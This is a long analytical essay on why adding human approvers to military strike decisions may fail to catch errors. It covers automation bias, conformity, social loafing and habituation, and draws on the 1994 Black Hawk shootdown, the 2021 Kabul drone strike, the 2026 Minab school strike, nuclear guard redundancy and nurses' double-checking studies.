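Experiments suggest that a group can follow bad advice from a machine more readily than one person. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked online volunteers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The volunteers saw eight facts about each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a program that some American states have used for this purpose. COMPAS was right in about 57% of the cases in the main test.

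All participants first practised on eight cases and learned how often the program had been right. Then 93 people judged six defendants alone, while 92 groups of two or three discussed the same kinds of cases in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer. Each correct answer earned 40 cents.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the program overall | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
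| Rejected it when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Gave the correct answer | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Following the program made groups more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Shared advice alone probably doesn't explain why groups followed wrong advice 68% of the time. If three people each followed it 53% of the time and took a majority vote, they would follow it about 54% of the time. The need to agree seems to have made groups more likely to follow it. In the chat logs, some groups used the program to break ties. One volunteer wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

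Unlike most firing rules, this experiment required the volunteers to give an answer, so a group that disagreed had to settle on one somehow. Officers under a unanimity rule have the advantage that they can leave the weapon unfired if they disagree. But a commander impatient for a decision could put them in much the same position as the volunteers.

One weakness of the experiment is its use of amateurs. Another is that the comparison was not fully random, since 22 of the people who worked alone did so because they couldn't form a group. That probably did not matter much, because the two sets of volunteers had performed alike in practice. Groups whose members judged defendants in different ways relied less on the program but were not noticeably more accurate.

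*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied people deciding alone in a simulated drone war. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot agree or disagree, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said it could make mistakes, and its answers were random.

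The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 135 people. The second repeated the test online with 423 people and three versions of the robot, including one that gave its verdicts only as text.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

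The design of the robot made little difference. Participants changed their answer in 65% of disagreements even with the text-only version. They were more reluctant to change it when they had first identified the people as civilians, which suggests they took the stakes seriously.

The laboratory figures imply that a participant ends up wrong about 66% of the time after wrong advice and about 9% of the time after right advice. If two participants judged the same target and shared nothing but the advice, both would be wrong about 43% of the time after wrong advice. Without any advice, both would be wrong about 8% of the time.

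Advice would have to be right more than about 67% of the time to make a single participant more accurate, but about 84% of the time to reduce how often both members of a pair were wrong. These estimates assume that people would respond to a good adviser as they did to a random one, which is doubtful if they can see how often the adviser is right.

The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task did not resemble real military procedures. Participants also never learned whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to discover that the robot was useless. The online experiment shows that the effect holds in a larger and more varied sample, but a replication by another team, with trained analysts as participants, would be more informative.

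*Robots in the moral loop* found more resistance to moral advice from a machine. People who received a robot's advice on a military dilemma often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none reported following it blindly. This is compatible with the results from Holbrook's team, because people may trust a machine to recognise a launcher but not to decide whether killing is justified. People may also follow advice more than they admit, and these findings come from what participants wrote, whereas Holbrook's team measured what people did.

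### Shared information and pressure to agree

Approvers can also end up with the same wrong answer because one of them gives way to the others under pressure, either dropping a doubt or keeping quiet about it. When shared information is the problem, each officer would be wrong even if he were alone.

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested how group pressure affects people's answers. He gave participants the easy task of saying which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The participants went along with the actors about a third of the time. They did so much less often when one actor gave the right answer or when they could write their answers privately. This kind of *conformity* adds mistakes that nobody's own evidence supports.

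*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to notice and interpret evidence in ways that fit what one already believes. It becomes a common cause of error if all the approvers start with the same expectation. Three officers who have just heard that a launcher is on that road may each mistake the pipes for one.

The simplest way to tell whether a shared mistake comes from social pressure or shared information is to have officers write down their answers before they talk. If they all write the same wrong answer, the mistake came from what they saw or expected to see. If their answers differ and the doubts disappear in discussion, they are giving way to one another. Putting officers in separate rooms would reduce the pressure but wouldn't stop a false report that reaches every room from misleading them all.

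### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone meant to protect the Kurds from Iraqi aircraft. Official investigations established that several checks failed one after another:

1. The flight schedule. The F-15 pilots' information about the day's flights didn't lead them to expect friendly helicopters in the zone. They believed that nobody was supposed to enter before fighters had searched it.
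2. The radar plane. Controllers on an AWACS, an aircraft that directs others by radar, had earlier spoken to the helicopters and labelled them as friendly. They lost them on radar in the mountains, and the label later disappeared from their screens. When the lead pilot first reported a contact, a controller replied that he saw nothing there. When the pilot reported it again, the controller confirmed a radar return but didn't say whose it was.
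3. Electronic identification. The fighters sent coded queries to the helicopters. The helicopters' equipment was using the wrong code for the zone. A second, encrypted system should also have identified them, but it gave the pilots no lasting friendly reply, for reasons that investigators couldn't fully explain.
4. The lead pilot's look. He flew past and identified the helicopters as Hinds, a Soviet-made type that Iraq used. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks, which made them look more like Hinds.
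5. The wingman's look. The lead pilot asked him to confirm. He replied "Tally two", which means that he could see two aircraft, and the lead pilot took it to mean that he agreed they were Hinds. The wingman later said that he hadn't positively identified them.

The lead pilot announced that he was engaging, and nobody on the AWACS told him to stop.

If five independent checks each missed a friendly aircraft one time in ten, all five would miss it one time in 100,000. But the first three checks were far from independent, because the same gap between two services weakened them all. The Army's helicopters operated largely outside the Air Force's planning system, so the fighter pilots didn't know when the helicopters would fly, the helicopter crews didn't know to change their code inside the zone, and the helicopters were on a different radio frequency from the fighters.

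The pilots already had reason to think the helicopters were hostile when they approached, so their visual identification was not an independent check either. Someone who has been told that no friendly aircraft are in the area, and has received no friendly signal, will more readily mistake a friendly helicopter for a Hind during a fast pass.

The wingman outranked the lead pilot, so pressure from a superior doesn't explain his answer. He may have deferred to the lead pilot as leader of the flight, or just assumed that the identification was right. Either way, his two-word reply left out the most important information he had, which was that he wasn't sure. If the procedure had required him to name the type of aircraft before hearing the leader's answer, he would have had to admit his doubt or misidentify the aircraft independently.

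### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and American forces expected another attack.

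This is a rough reconstruction of the decision from public facts. Intelligence reports warned that attackers might use a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. Analysts saw one stop at a place they associated with the Islamic State's local branch and followed it for about eight hours. They watched men load it with objects they took for explosives. *New York Times* reporters later concluded that the objects were probably water containers. The people responsible for the strike judged the car an imminent threat to the airport and fired after concluding that no civilians were close enough to be harmed.

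Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike. In November 2021 he attributed it to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and found no violation of the laws of war. He said those involved had sincerely believed the car was a threat. The video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the missile launch, though he thought the child was easy to miss at the time.

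Confirmation bias can make eight hours of surveillance, normally a strong safeguard, increase the risk of a mistaken strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a given Corolla has a 1% chance of carrying a bomb, and that analysts see one ambiguous event each hour, such as a man lifting a container. If an aid worker is as likely as a bomber to do each of these things, the estimate should stay at 1%. If analysts treat each event as twice as likely with a bomber, eight events multiply the odds by 256 and raise the estimate to about 72%. More approvers watching the same video with the same expectation would reach the same figure.

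Said's findings point more to a shared expectation than to officers suppressing their doubts. He recommended, among other things, including a "red team", people whose job is to challenge the prevailing interpretation. They would help only if they were free to argue that the car was harmless and had enough time to look for evidence of it. In Kabul, that might have meant asking who owned the building where the car stopped, instead of watching for another hour.

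### The school in Minab

After Kabul, the Biden administration built up specialist teams in the Pentagon to prevent civilian deaths. By the time the United States attacked Iran in 2026, the Trump administration had cut most of these teams. On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

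The facts are less certain than in the other two cases. Within days of the strike on the Iranian girls' school, US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible, two officials told Stewart and Ali (*Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside the command that carried out the attack (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). The Pentagon had not published the results by mid-October, and officials planned to wait until after the November elections (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Most of what follows therefore depends on unnamed officials who described the investigation to reporters.

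| Check | What reporters have established |
|---|---|
| The target database | Listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, though walls had separated the school from the military base by 2017 |
| Analysts' reviews | One analyst noted changes in 2019, in a system with no connection to the main database |
| Optional vetting of the intelligence | Unclear whether it took place |
| Selection of first-day targets | Staff used the Maven Smart System, which produced the site among its recommended targets |
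| Civilian-harm review | Did not take place |
| Lawyers, commanders and launch crew | Normally take part, but what each did about this target is not public |

The school had been part of a military compound, so the label may once have been correct. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that people reviewed the building several times without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. The 2019 analyst had noticed what everyone later missed, but the approvers could not easily see his note.

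Palantir's Maven software combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff choose and plan strikes. It cut work that used to take hours to a few minutes. Some staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though investigators couldn't establish why. Palantir says identifying such deficiencies isn't its responsibility. Anyone who thought the software had checked the age of the data would have had less reason to check it themselves.

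The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that the available reporting does not show an AI system independently deciding to attack the school, although several accounts blame excessive reliance on AI. The wrong label was older than the software, and a careful officer using a paper file from the same database could have made the same mistake. The software probably helped people process the label faster and gave them the false impression that it had been checked.

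The command planned more than 1,000 strikes for the first 24 hours. If one database entry in 200 were out of date in a way that concealed a school or a clinic, approvers who relied on the database would approve about five such sites, however many approvers there were. Using missiles also removed one of the usual last checks, because a bomber's crew may see a playground, but sailors who launch a Tomahawk from a distant ship have only the coordinates.

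Nothing published so far suggests that an approver recognised the school but gave in to pressure from colleagues. Time pressure clearly mattered, since officials told the Los Angeles Times that the demand for an overwhelming attack shortened the period for finalising targets. But another day would have helped the same staff only if they had used it to look somewhere else. The command's civilian-harm team might have done that by mapping the surrounding area, but Hegseth's cuts had reduced it from ten people to one, and planners didn't involve it. Officials were unsure whether its review would have raised questions about the site.

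United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. It is hard to argue that further verification wasn't feasible, because independent evidence was easy to obtain. The school had its own website, and commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls and play markings.

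If an officer had spent ten minutes comparing each of 1,000 targets with maps, recent images and local websites, the job would have taken about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. He wouldn't have needed secret intelligence, and his sources would have had little in common with the database. He would still have missed some hidden civilian sites. An enemy could also put a false school on a map, so a match should prompt someone to check the target again, not automatically remove it from the list.

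## How adding approvers can weaken each check

The tables so far are mostly based on the assumption that each officer works as hard in a group as alone. But people can put in less effort when they share a task, an effect called social loafing, so two approvers may stop no more bad strikes than one.

### Why more guards may mean less security

The political scientist Scott Sagan described how adding people can weaken security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guards at nuclear sites. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to post more guards. Sagan warned that this could backfire through common faults, shirking and overcompensation.

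Sagan argues that an extra component can introduce a common fault, which is the same thing as the common causes discussed earlier. A second aircraft engine helps if the first one stops, but each additional engine could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each additional guard in a guard force could secretly work for the attackers. If each recruit has a 1% chance of doing so, a force of five has about a 5% chance of containing at least one such guard, and a force of twenty has about an 18% chance.

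Shirking is another name for social loafing. Overcompensation means taking more risk because a safeguard exists, as when managers who feel well protected open more dangerous facilities.

Infiltrators are less of a problem among approvers, at least when all of them must agree, because a rogue approver can block strikes but can't cause one. But an extra approver can lead the whole group into the same mistake if the others defer to him. Suppose two captains who judge independently together let through 1% of bad proposals. A general joins them, and the captains start approving whatever he approves. If he approves 10% of bad proposals, so does the group, which is ten times the rate before he joined.

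Overcompensation could easily affect air strikes. A headquarters that trusts its second approver may let analysts nominate more targets on thinner evidence. In the earlier example, a single approver who receives 1,000 proposals, 200 of them bad, allows 20 wrongful strikes. If the headquarters adds a second approver and sends the pair 5,000 proposals, half of them bad, they will allow 25 wrongful strikes, even though neither is less careful than before.

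### How quickly effort falls

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's argument shows that the number of guards must be chosen carefully, not that extra guards are useless. Whether they help depends on how quickly effort falls as guards are added. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is effective 75% of the time, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compared this with cases in which each additional guard lowers his colleagues' effectiveness by 15% or only 5% of its current level.

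If each of $n$ guards is effective with probability $e$ and one effective guard is enough, the force succeeds with probability $1-(1-e)^n$. The same formula gives the chance that at least one of $n$ independent approvers recognises a bad proposal.

| Guards | Lose 15 points per extra guard | Lose 15% per extra guard | Lose 5% per extra guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Two | 84% | 87% | 92% |
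| Three | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| Four | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| Five | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| Six | 0% | 91% | 99% |

With Sagan's numbers, adding a third guard already does slight harm, and six guards stop nobody. Bunn finds percentage losses more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't believe the guards become useless. This is weak evidence, since Sagan's complaint is that such people overrate extra guards, but it is still hard to believe that six guards would achieve nothing.

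Bunn also gives reasons why extra guards might make each guard more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might give them a reason to stay. Approvers could gain courage in the same way. A captain who wouldn't refuse a general's proposal alone might refuse it if two colleagues were likely to refuse as well.

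Bunn points out that managers who need more guards quickly may lengthen shifts, shorten training or lower hiring standards. A headquarters that quickly needs twice as many legal advisers could make the same mistakes. Bunn's main point is that nobody has published data on how strong any of these effects are. He suggests collecting some from mock attacks, though guards who know they are being tested probably shirk less than usual.

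In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three effects on a computer. The simulated managers hired guards whenever security seemed too low. Without any of the three effects, hiring raised security to the desired level. When the model included infiltrators, and the managers' ability to supervise didn't grow with the number of guards, security rose for a while and then fell. The managers responded by hiring more guards, which let in more infiltrators.

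Shirking alone wasted effort without making the site less secure, but it worsened the damage from infiltrators. Overcompensation alone didn't reduce security either, though it used up the site's safety margin. Ghaffarzadegan therefore took the results to support common faults and shirking, but not overcompensation, as causes of backfiring.

The result for shirking depends on the assumption that each guard keeps at least 55% of his normal effectiveness, however large the force becomes. In Ghaffarzadegan's numbers, a force 20% larger than the site needs is 16% weaker than one of the right size, because each guard works at only 70%. A force twice as large as needed is 10% stronger, because each guard still works at 55%. Managers who keep hiring therefore end up with a slightly stronger force, which could not happen if effectiveness fell to zero, as in Sagan's example. The simulation only works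 out the consequences of each assumption, so learning how real guards or officers behave requires observing them.

### Pairs who monitor a machine

Even a diligent officer may check less when he has a partner, because his own checking then makes less difference. If he works alone and reads 200 bad proposals carefully, he stops 180 of them. If an equally careful partner reads them too, the officer's work stops only 18 more than the partner would stop alone. He might reasonably spend the time on his other duties, but if his partner does the same, nobody reads the proposals carefully. In *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, another reply to Sagan, Carroll (2004) sees this mutual reliance in the Black Hawk shootdown, where each pilot assumed that the other had identified the helicopters correctly.

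*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment on whether a second crew member prevents automation bias. In it, 144 students formed 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. They flew a simulated aircraft by tracking a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. A program prompted them to press a button when an event occurred, such as a gauge entering its red zone. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The experimenters told participants that the program could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

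On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (omission errors) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (commission errors). Adding a second crew member made no significant difference to either. If each person missed 1.85 of the six events, two people checking independently would both miss only about 0.6 of them.

Training helped somewhat. Participants with normal training, who were told only that they could check the program's instructions, followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Those taught about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group. But none of the training reduced omission errors, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect.

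The experiment probably understates what a second approver could do. The co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a mistake had to speak up in time. Under a unanimity rule, the co-pilot could have stopped the action by withholding approval. Finding no difference in a study this size also doesn't show that the second person was useless, and trained crews might work together better than students who have just met.

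Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), measured effort directly by counting how often people checked. Thirty-six participants, nearly all students, supervised a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes while doing two other tasks. The plant's automation made 144 decisions, and participants could verify each one by opening two readings. Some worked alone, while others shared the checking with a partner behind a partition and were told that only their joint performance would count.

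| | Decisions fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| A person working alone | 112 |
| Each person with a partner | 85 |
| At least one of the two partners | 125 |
| Two partners, if each checked as much as a person alone | 137 |

The last row is a calculation that assumes the partners choose what to check independently. The difference between 112 and 125 was not statistically significant, but with so few participants the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Pairs had a clear lead in the first eight minutes and lost most of it later, as people working alone checked more and people with partners checked slightly less. An officer on a twelve-hour shift would have much longer to get used to relying on his colleague.

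Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured how many automation failures people found when working alone or in pairs. Participants who shared the task and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than those who worked alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as well as people working alone, and pairs outperformed individuals. The loafing therefore depended largely on whether each person's misses would be identified.

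In these studies, partners worked at the same time, but officers often approve a strike one after another. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that very little experimental research has examined loafing among redundant checkers, and that most of it looks at people working at the same time.

A blind check should help when approvals come in sequence. In the earlier example, if the second officer sees only the proposals that the first has passed, one in 39 is bad. If he checks all 1,000 without knowing what the first decided, one in five is bad, so careful reading finds a bad proposal far more often. He would have 28% more proposals to read, and he would still have some reason to loaf because he would know that a colleague was checking too. Individual feedback deals with this, because he can't rely on his colleague's result to cover his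 own mistakes.

### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check some medicines before a patient receives them. In an *independent* check, each nurse works out the dose without knowing the other's answer. In a *primed* check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, perhaps by holding up a syringe and asking her to agree that it contains five millilitres. The second nurse may then see five millilitres because she has just heard the number.

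Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, review 14 studies of whether nurses follow these rules and how hospitals could get them to. In one of them, published in 2021, Westbrook and others observed nurses at an Australian children's hospital, whose policy called for independent checks. These are the results for 3,563 doses that required a second nurse:

| What the nurses did | Share of doses |
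|---|---|
| Independent check | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 6.5% |

An auditor would have found that two nurses nearly always took part in the check, but that they failed to check independently 99% of the time. In a British children's hospital, nurses followed most steps of the double-checking procedure more than 90% of the time, but independently checked the dose calculation in only 30% of cases. A second opinion seems most useful for the calculation, since a nurse who misplaces a decimal point can give ten times the intended dose.

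The evidence that two-nurse checks reduce errors is thin. Zhao and colleagues report that a 2020 review by Koyama and others found only three good-quality studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) cites an older study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did. If the second nurse had independently caught 90% of the first one's mistakes, the rate would have fallen to about 0.3.

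These disappointing results show how hard it is to make busy people check independently. They don't show that independent checks fail, because hospitals may rarely have tried them. According to Zhao and colleagues, nurses skip or shorten checks when the ward is short-staffed, when interruptions are frequent and when no second nurse is free. Junior nurses can also be reluctant to question senior ones. An operations centre during a war is likely to have all of these problems. An inherited label such as "launcher" also primes the second officer to see a launcher.

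Nurses also told researchers that they were more likely to double-check when they had less confidence in their colleagues. This fits the view in *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997) that a person's effort depends on how reliable he thinks the other checks are. Looking harder when a colleague is careless is sensible, but the same habit means that an excellent first approver may lead the second to check less carefully.

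Schwappach and colleagues surveyed 274 cancer nurses in three Swiss hospitals. About 95% were convinced that double-checking, as their hospital did it, was beneficial. But 28% said it was often a superficial routine, and 45% said two people sometimes made the same mistake. About 30% said some colleagues relied too much on the second person, but only 15% admitted doing so themselves. Officers may be just as confident about their own checks, so asking them how carefully they read proposals is unlikely to reveal much.

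### How much loafing a pair can afford

If a careful officer working alone wrongly approves 10% of bad strike proposals, two independent approvers are no better at stopping them once each wrongly approves about 32%, because 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.10. In general, the break-even rate for each approver is the square root of the single officer's rate.

| Bad proposals a lone officer approves | Break-even rate for each of two officers | Fall in the share each one catches |
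|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 32% | 24% |
| 30% | 55% | 35% |

The better officers are at catching bad proposals alone, the smaller the drop in performance that cancels the benefit of adding a second officer. If each would catch 99% alone, the benefit disappears when both catch 9% fewer. If each would catch 90% alone, it disappears when both catch 24% fewer, almost exactly the 25% drop that Cymek found among students at a simulated plant. With a 25% drop, the two officers together would let through about 10.6% of bad proposals, slightly more than the 10% that one careful officer would miss. Officers' performance may drop more or less than the students' did, but a drop large enough to cancel the benefit is clearly possible.

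Two officers can do worse than one careful officer even if they read most proposals. Suppose a careful officer approves 10% of bad proposals and 95% of good ones. If two officers each sign 24% of proposals without reading them and judge the rest carefully, each approves about 32% of the bad ones and 96% of the good ones. If they skip proposals independently, together they approve 10% of the bad and 92.5% of the good, so they stop no more bad strikes than one careful officer and block more good ones. If both skip the same proposals, perhaps those that arrive at four in the morning, the pair approves about 25% of the bad ones.

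If officers share some mistakes, their error rates can rise even less before two officers are no better than one working alone. When a common cause accounts for 30% of each officer's wrongful approvals, the break-even point comes when each wrongly approves about 24% of bad proposals. This assumes that shared mistakes grow in proportion to separate ones. If a false report fools both officers on 3% of bad proposals however hard they work, and only their separate mistakes become more common, the break-even rate is about 29%.

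If all three approvers erred independently, adding the third would allow more loafing, because each could err 46% of the time before the group did worse than one careful officer. If 30% of each approver's errors come from a cause common to all three, that limit falls to about 30%. A third approver therefore does little to make up for two officers who don't read what they sign, especially if adding a third makes them read even less.

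### Who answers for a wrongful strike

Having several approvers can also make it harder to say who is to blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands*: when many people contribute to a harmful decision, it may be hard to find anyone who is fully responsible for it. In the Minab school strike, a commander and the people who maintained the database could both be telling the truth if he said that he relied on the target file and they said that they never ordered an attack.

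People may also feel less responsible for a decision they share, which gives them a reason to check less carefully. In the Swiss survey, 49% of the nurses agreed that double-checking shares responsibility. This could mean that each nurse bears half of the responsibility or that each bears all of it. The second interpretation makes more sense under a unanimity rule. If three officers must all approve a strike, each can prevent it by refusing, so none can say that his approval made no difference.

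Under a 2-of-3 rule, if all three officers approve a strike on a school, each can truthfully say that it would have gone ahead without his approval. They still did wrong, because together they caused the deaths and each approved the strike without checking properly. But officers may be tempted by the excuse, and one who expects to be outvoted may not bother to read the file. Requiring unanimity has an advantage here that the error tables don't show, because any one officer's refusal would stop the strike.

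Legal responsibility is harder to establish because criminal law generally considers what each person knew and intended. Suppose an analyst knows that a building is a school but has no part in the attack, while the officer who approves the attack believes the building is a barracks. Together they had enough information to prevent the strike, but perhaps neither is guilty of a war crime. The state can still be responsible for breaking the law, and military courts can punish negligence, though prosecutors have to show who neglected which duty.

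Punishment is rare. After the Black Hawk shootdown, the Air Force court-martialled one person, an officer on the radar plane, and the court acquitted him. The Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike. These outcomes don't prove that the number of people involved protected anyone, because the law also tolerates many honest mistakes by people who act alone.

The best reply to the problem of many hands is that each approver can be answerable by name for a particular judgement. One officer could answer for whether the video shows launch tubes, and another for whether the building is still in military use. Neither could excuse a poor check by pointing to the other's signature. Cymek's results on individual feedback suggest that this would also make approvers work harder.

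Schwappach and colleagues describe a study at one hospital where nurses strongly opposed a switch from double to single checking. A year and a half after the change, they welcomed it and felt more accountable for the medicines they gave. This suggests that having a second checker had weakened their sense of responsibility, though it doesn't show that they made fewer mistakes.

Signatures don't show whether approvers worked independently. Two nurses can both sign for a dose after one has told the other what result to expect, and the record will look the same as if each had checked it separately. Someone has to be able to find out later what each approver examined and whether the approver was right.

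Blame can also make approvers too cautious. An officer who could lose his career over a wrongful strike, but would face no consequences for a wrongful refusal, has a reason to refuse. If this led each of two officers to refuse 15% of good strikes instead of 5%, the pair would approve about 72% of them instead of 90%. A military that holds officers accountable for their approvals should also review their refusals.

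## How repeated approval becomes routine

An officer can become habituated after a few hundred requests and stop reading them carefully. Unlike social loafing, habituation also affects people who work alone, so making each approver individually responsible may not prevent it.

### How scrutiny wears off

Suppose an officer receives 200 proposed strikes in a shift, two of them bad. Reading a file properly takes three minutes, so reading them all takes ten hours. If he is as careful as the approver in the earlier examples, he will usually catch both bad proposals, but he will also refuse about ten good ones, so about 85% of his refusals will be mistakes. The people who proposed those strikes will complain.

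An approver hears much less about wrongful approvals than about refusals. If he approves a strike on the wrong truck, perhaps nobody will ever inspect the wreck. Nearly all the criticism he receives is therefore for refusing too often, and the easiest way to avoid it is to approve faster.

Approvers are most likely to become less careful when they receive many requests, few of those requests are bad, time is short, they get no feedback, and refusing has negative consequences. Changing even one of these conditions could help. For example, an officer who learned every week which of his approvals had been wrong would have a reason to keep reading requests carefully.

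### Habituation, fatigue and justified trust

An officer may also read less because he is tired or because the source is reliable. A night's sleep helps a tired officer, but a habituated one signs just as quickly the next morning. An officer with justified trust reads more when he learns that the source has become less reliable.

Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, described something closer to habituation when he tested the company's Autopilot in 2016. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recounts that he became so comfortable that he missed motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Nothing suggests that he was tired. The system had worked well for him, but not for long enough to show that he could safely ignore the road.

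How much an officer should trust the source depends on how often it is wrong. If 10 of 1,000 proposals are bad, reading them all prevents 9 wrongful strikes and blocks about 50 rightful ones. Leaving aside the time it takes, reading is worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than about 5.5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If only one proposal in 1,000 is bad, the break-even ratio rises to about 55. The officer could then reasonably stop reading, but he would need good evidence that the source was that reliable.

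### What unread proposals cost

Suppose an approver examines a share $s$ of proposals and signs the rest unread. He stops a bad proposal only if he reads it and recognises it as bad, so he wrongly approves it with probability

$$1 - s(1-a)$$

where $a$ now applies only to the bad proposals he reads. The table uses the earlier example's approval rates of 10% and 95%, with a fifth of all proposals bad.

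| Share he examines | Bad proposals he approves | Independent approvers needed to match one who reads everything | Share of all proposals he approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 1 | 78% |
| 80% | 28% | 2 | 82% |
| 50% | 55% | 4 | 89% |
| 20% | 82% | 12 | 96% |
| 10% | 91% | 25 | 98% |

If four officers each read half of the proposals and must all approve a strike, they let through about 9% of the bad ones. That is only slightly better than a single officer who reads every proposal, and the four block more good strikes. If all four skip the same half, they let through about 50% of the bad ones.

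An officer can catch more bad proposals by reading the ones that look most suspicious. If the most suspicious half contains 80% of the bad proposals, reading that half cuts the share of bad proposals he approves from 55% to 28%. But this won't help with a school that the database lists as a barracks, because its file looks like any other.

### Rare problems are easy to miss

Even someone who looks at every case misses a larger share of problems when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did.

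Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many misses of rare targets were hasty key presses. When volunteers could correct their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that in harder searches people still missed many rare targets, even when they could correct themselves. An "are you sure?" button would therefore probably catch some slips but leave many real misjudgements.

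Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped test mammograms into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When half of the cases they saw had cancer, they missed 12%. An earlier laboratory study of chest X-rays found no significant effect of rarity, so the size of the effect may depend a good deal on the setting.

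The finding probably applies fairly well to an analyst who scans drone video for children or for signs that a supposed launcher is really a lorry carrying pipes, because his task is similar. It applies less well to a lawyer who reads a file and can take his time.

Approval in sequence makes the problem worse, because each good approver makes bad proposals rarer for the next. In the earlier example, the share of bad proposals falls from one in five for the first approver to one in 362 for the third. If this rarity raised the second approver's miss rate from 10% to 20% and the third's from 10% to 30%, while the first's stayed at 10%, the three would let through 0.6% of bad proposals, six times the 0.1% calculated for independent approvers.

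Wolfe and others (2007) found that when targets are rare, people mainly change their standard for reporting one. They more readily say that nothing is there, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. Approvers who shifted in the same way would wrongly approve more proposals and wrongly refuse fewer. Some of that shift is sensible when bad proposals are rare, but it could easily go too far when missing one means killing a family.

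### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription might be dangerous, such as when two drugs interact. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and others found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. A doctor who clicks past a warning resembles an officer who signs a proposal without reading it, because the action goes ahead in both cases.

Doctors are often right to override an alert. In a 2018 study of hospital inpatients by Nanji and others, doctors overrode about 73% of alerts, and reviewers judged 60% of those overrides appropriate. By that judgment, doctors wrongly dismissed about 29% of all alerts, which is serious but much less alarming than 73%.

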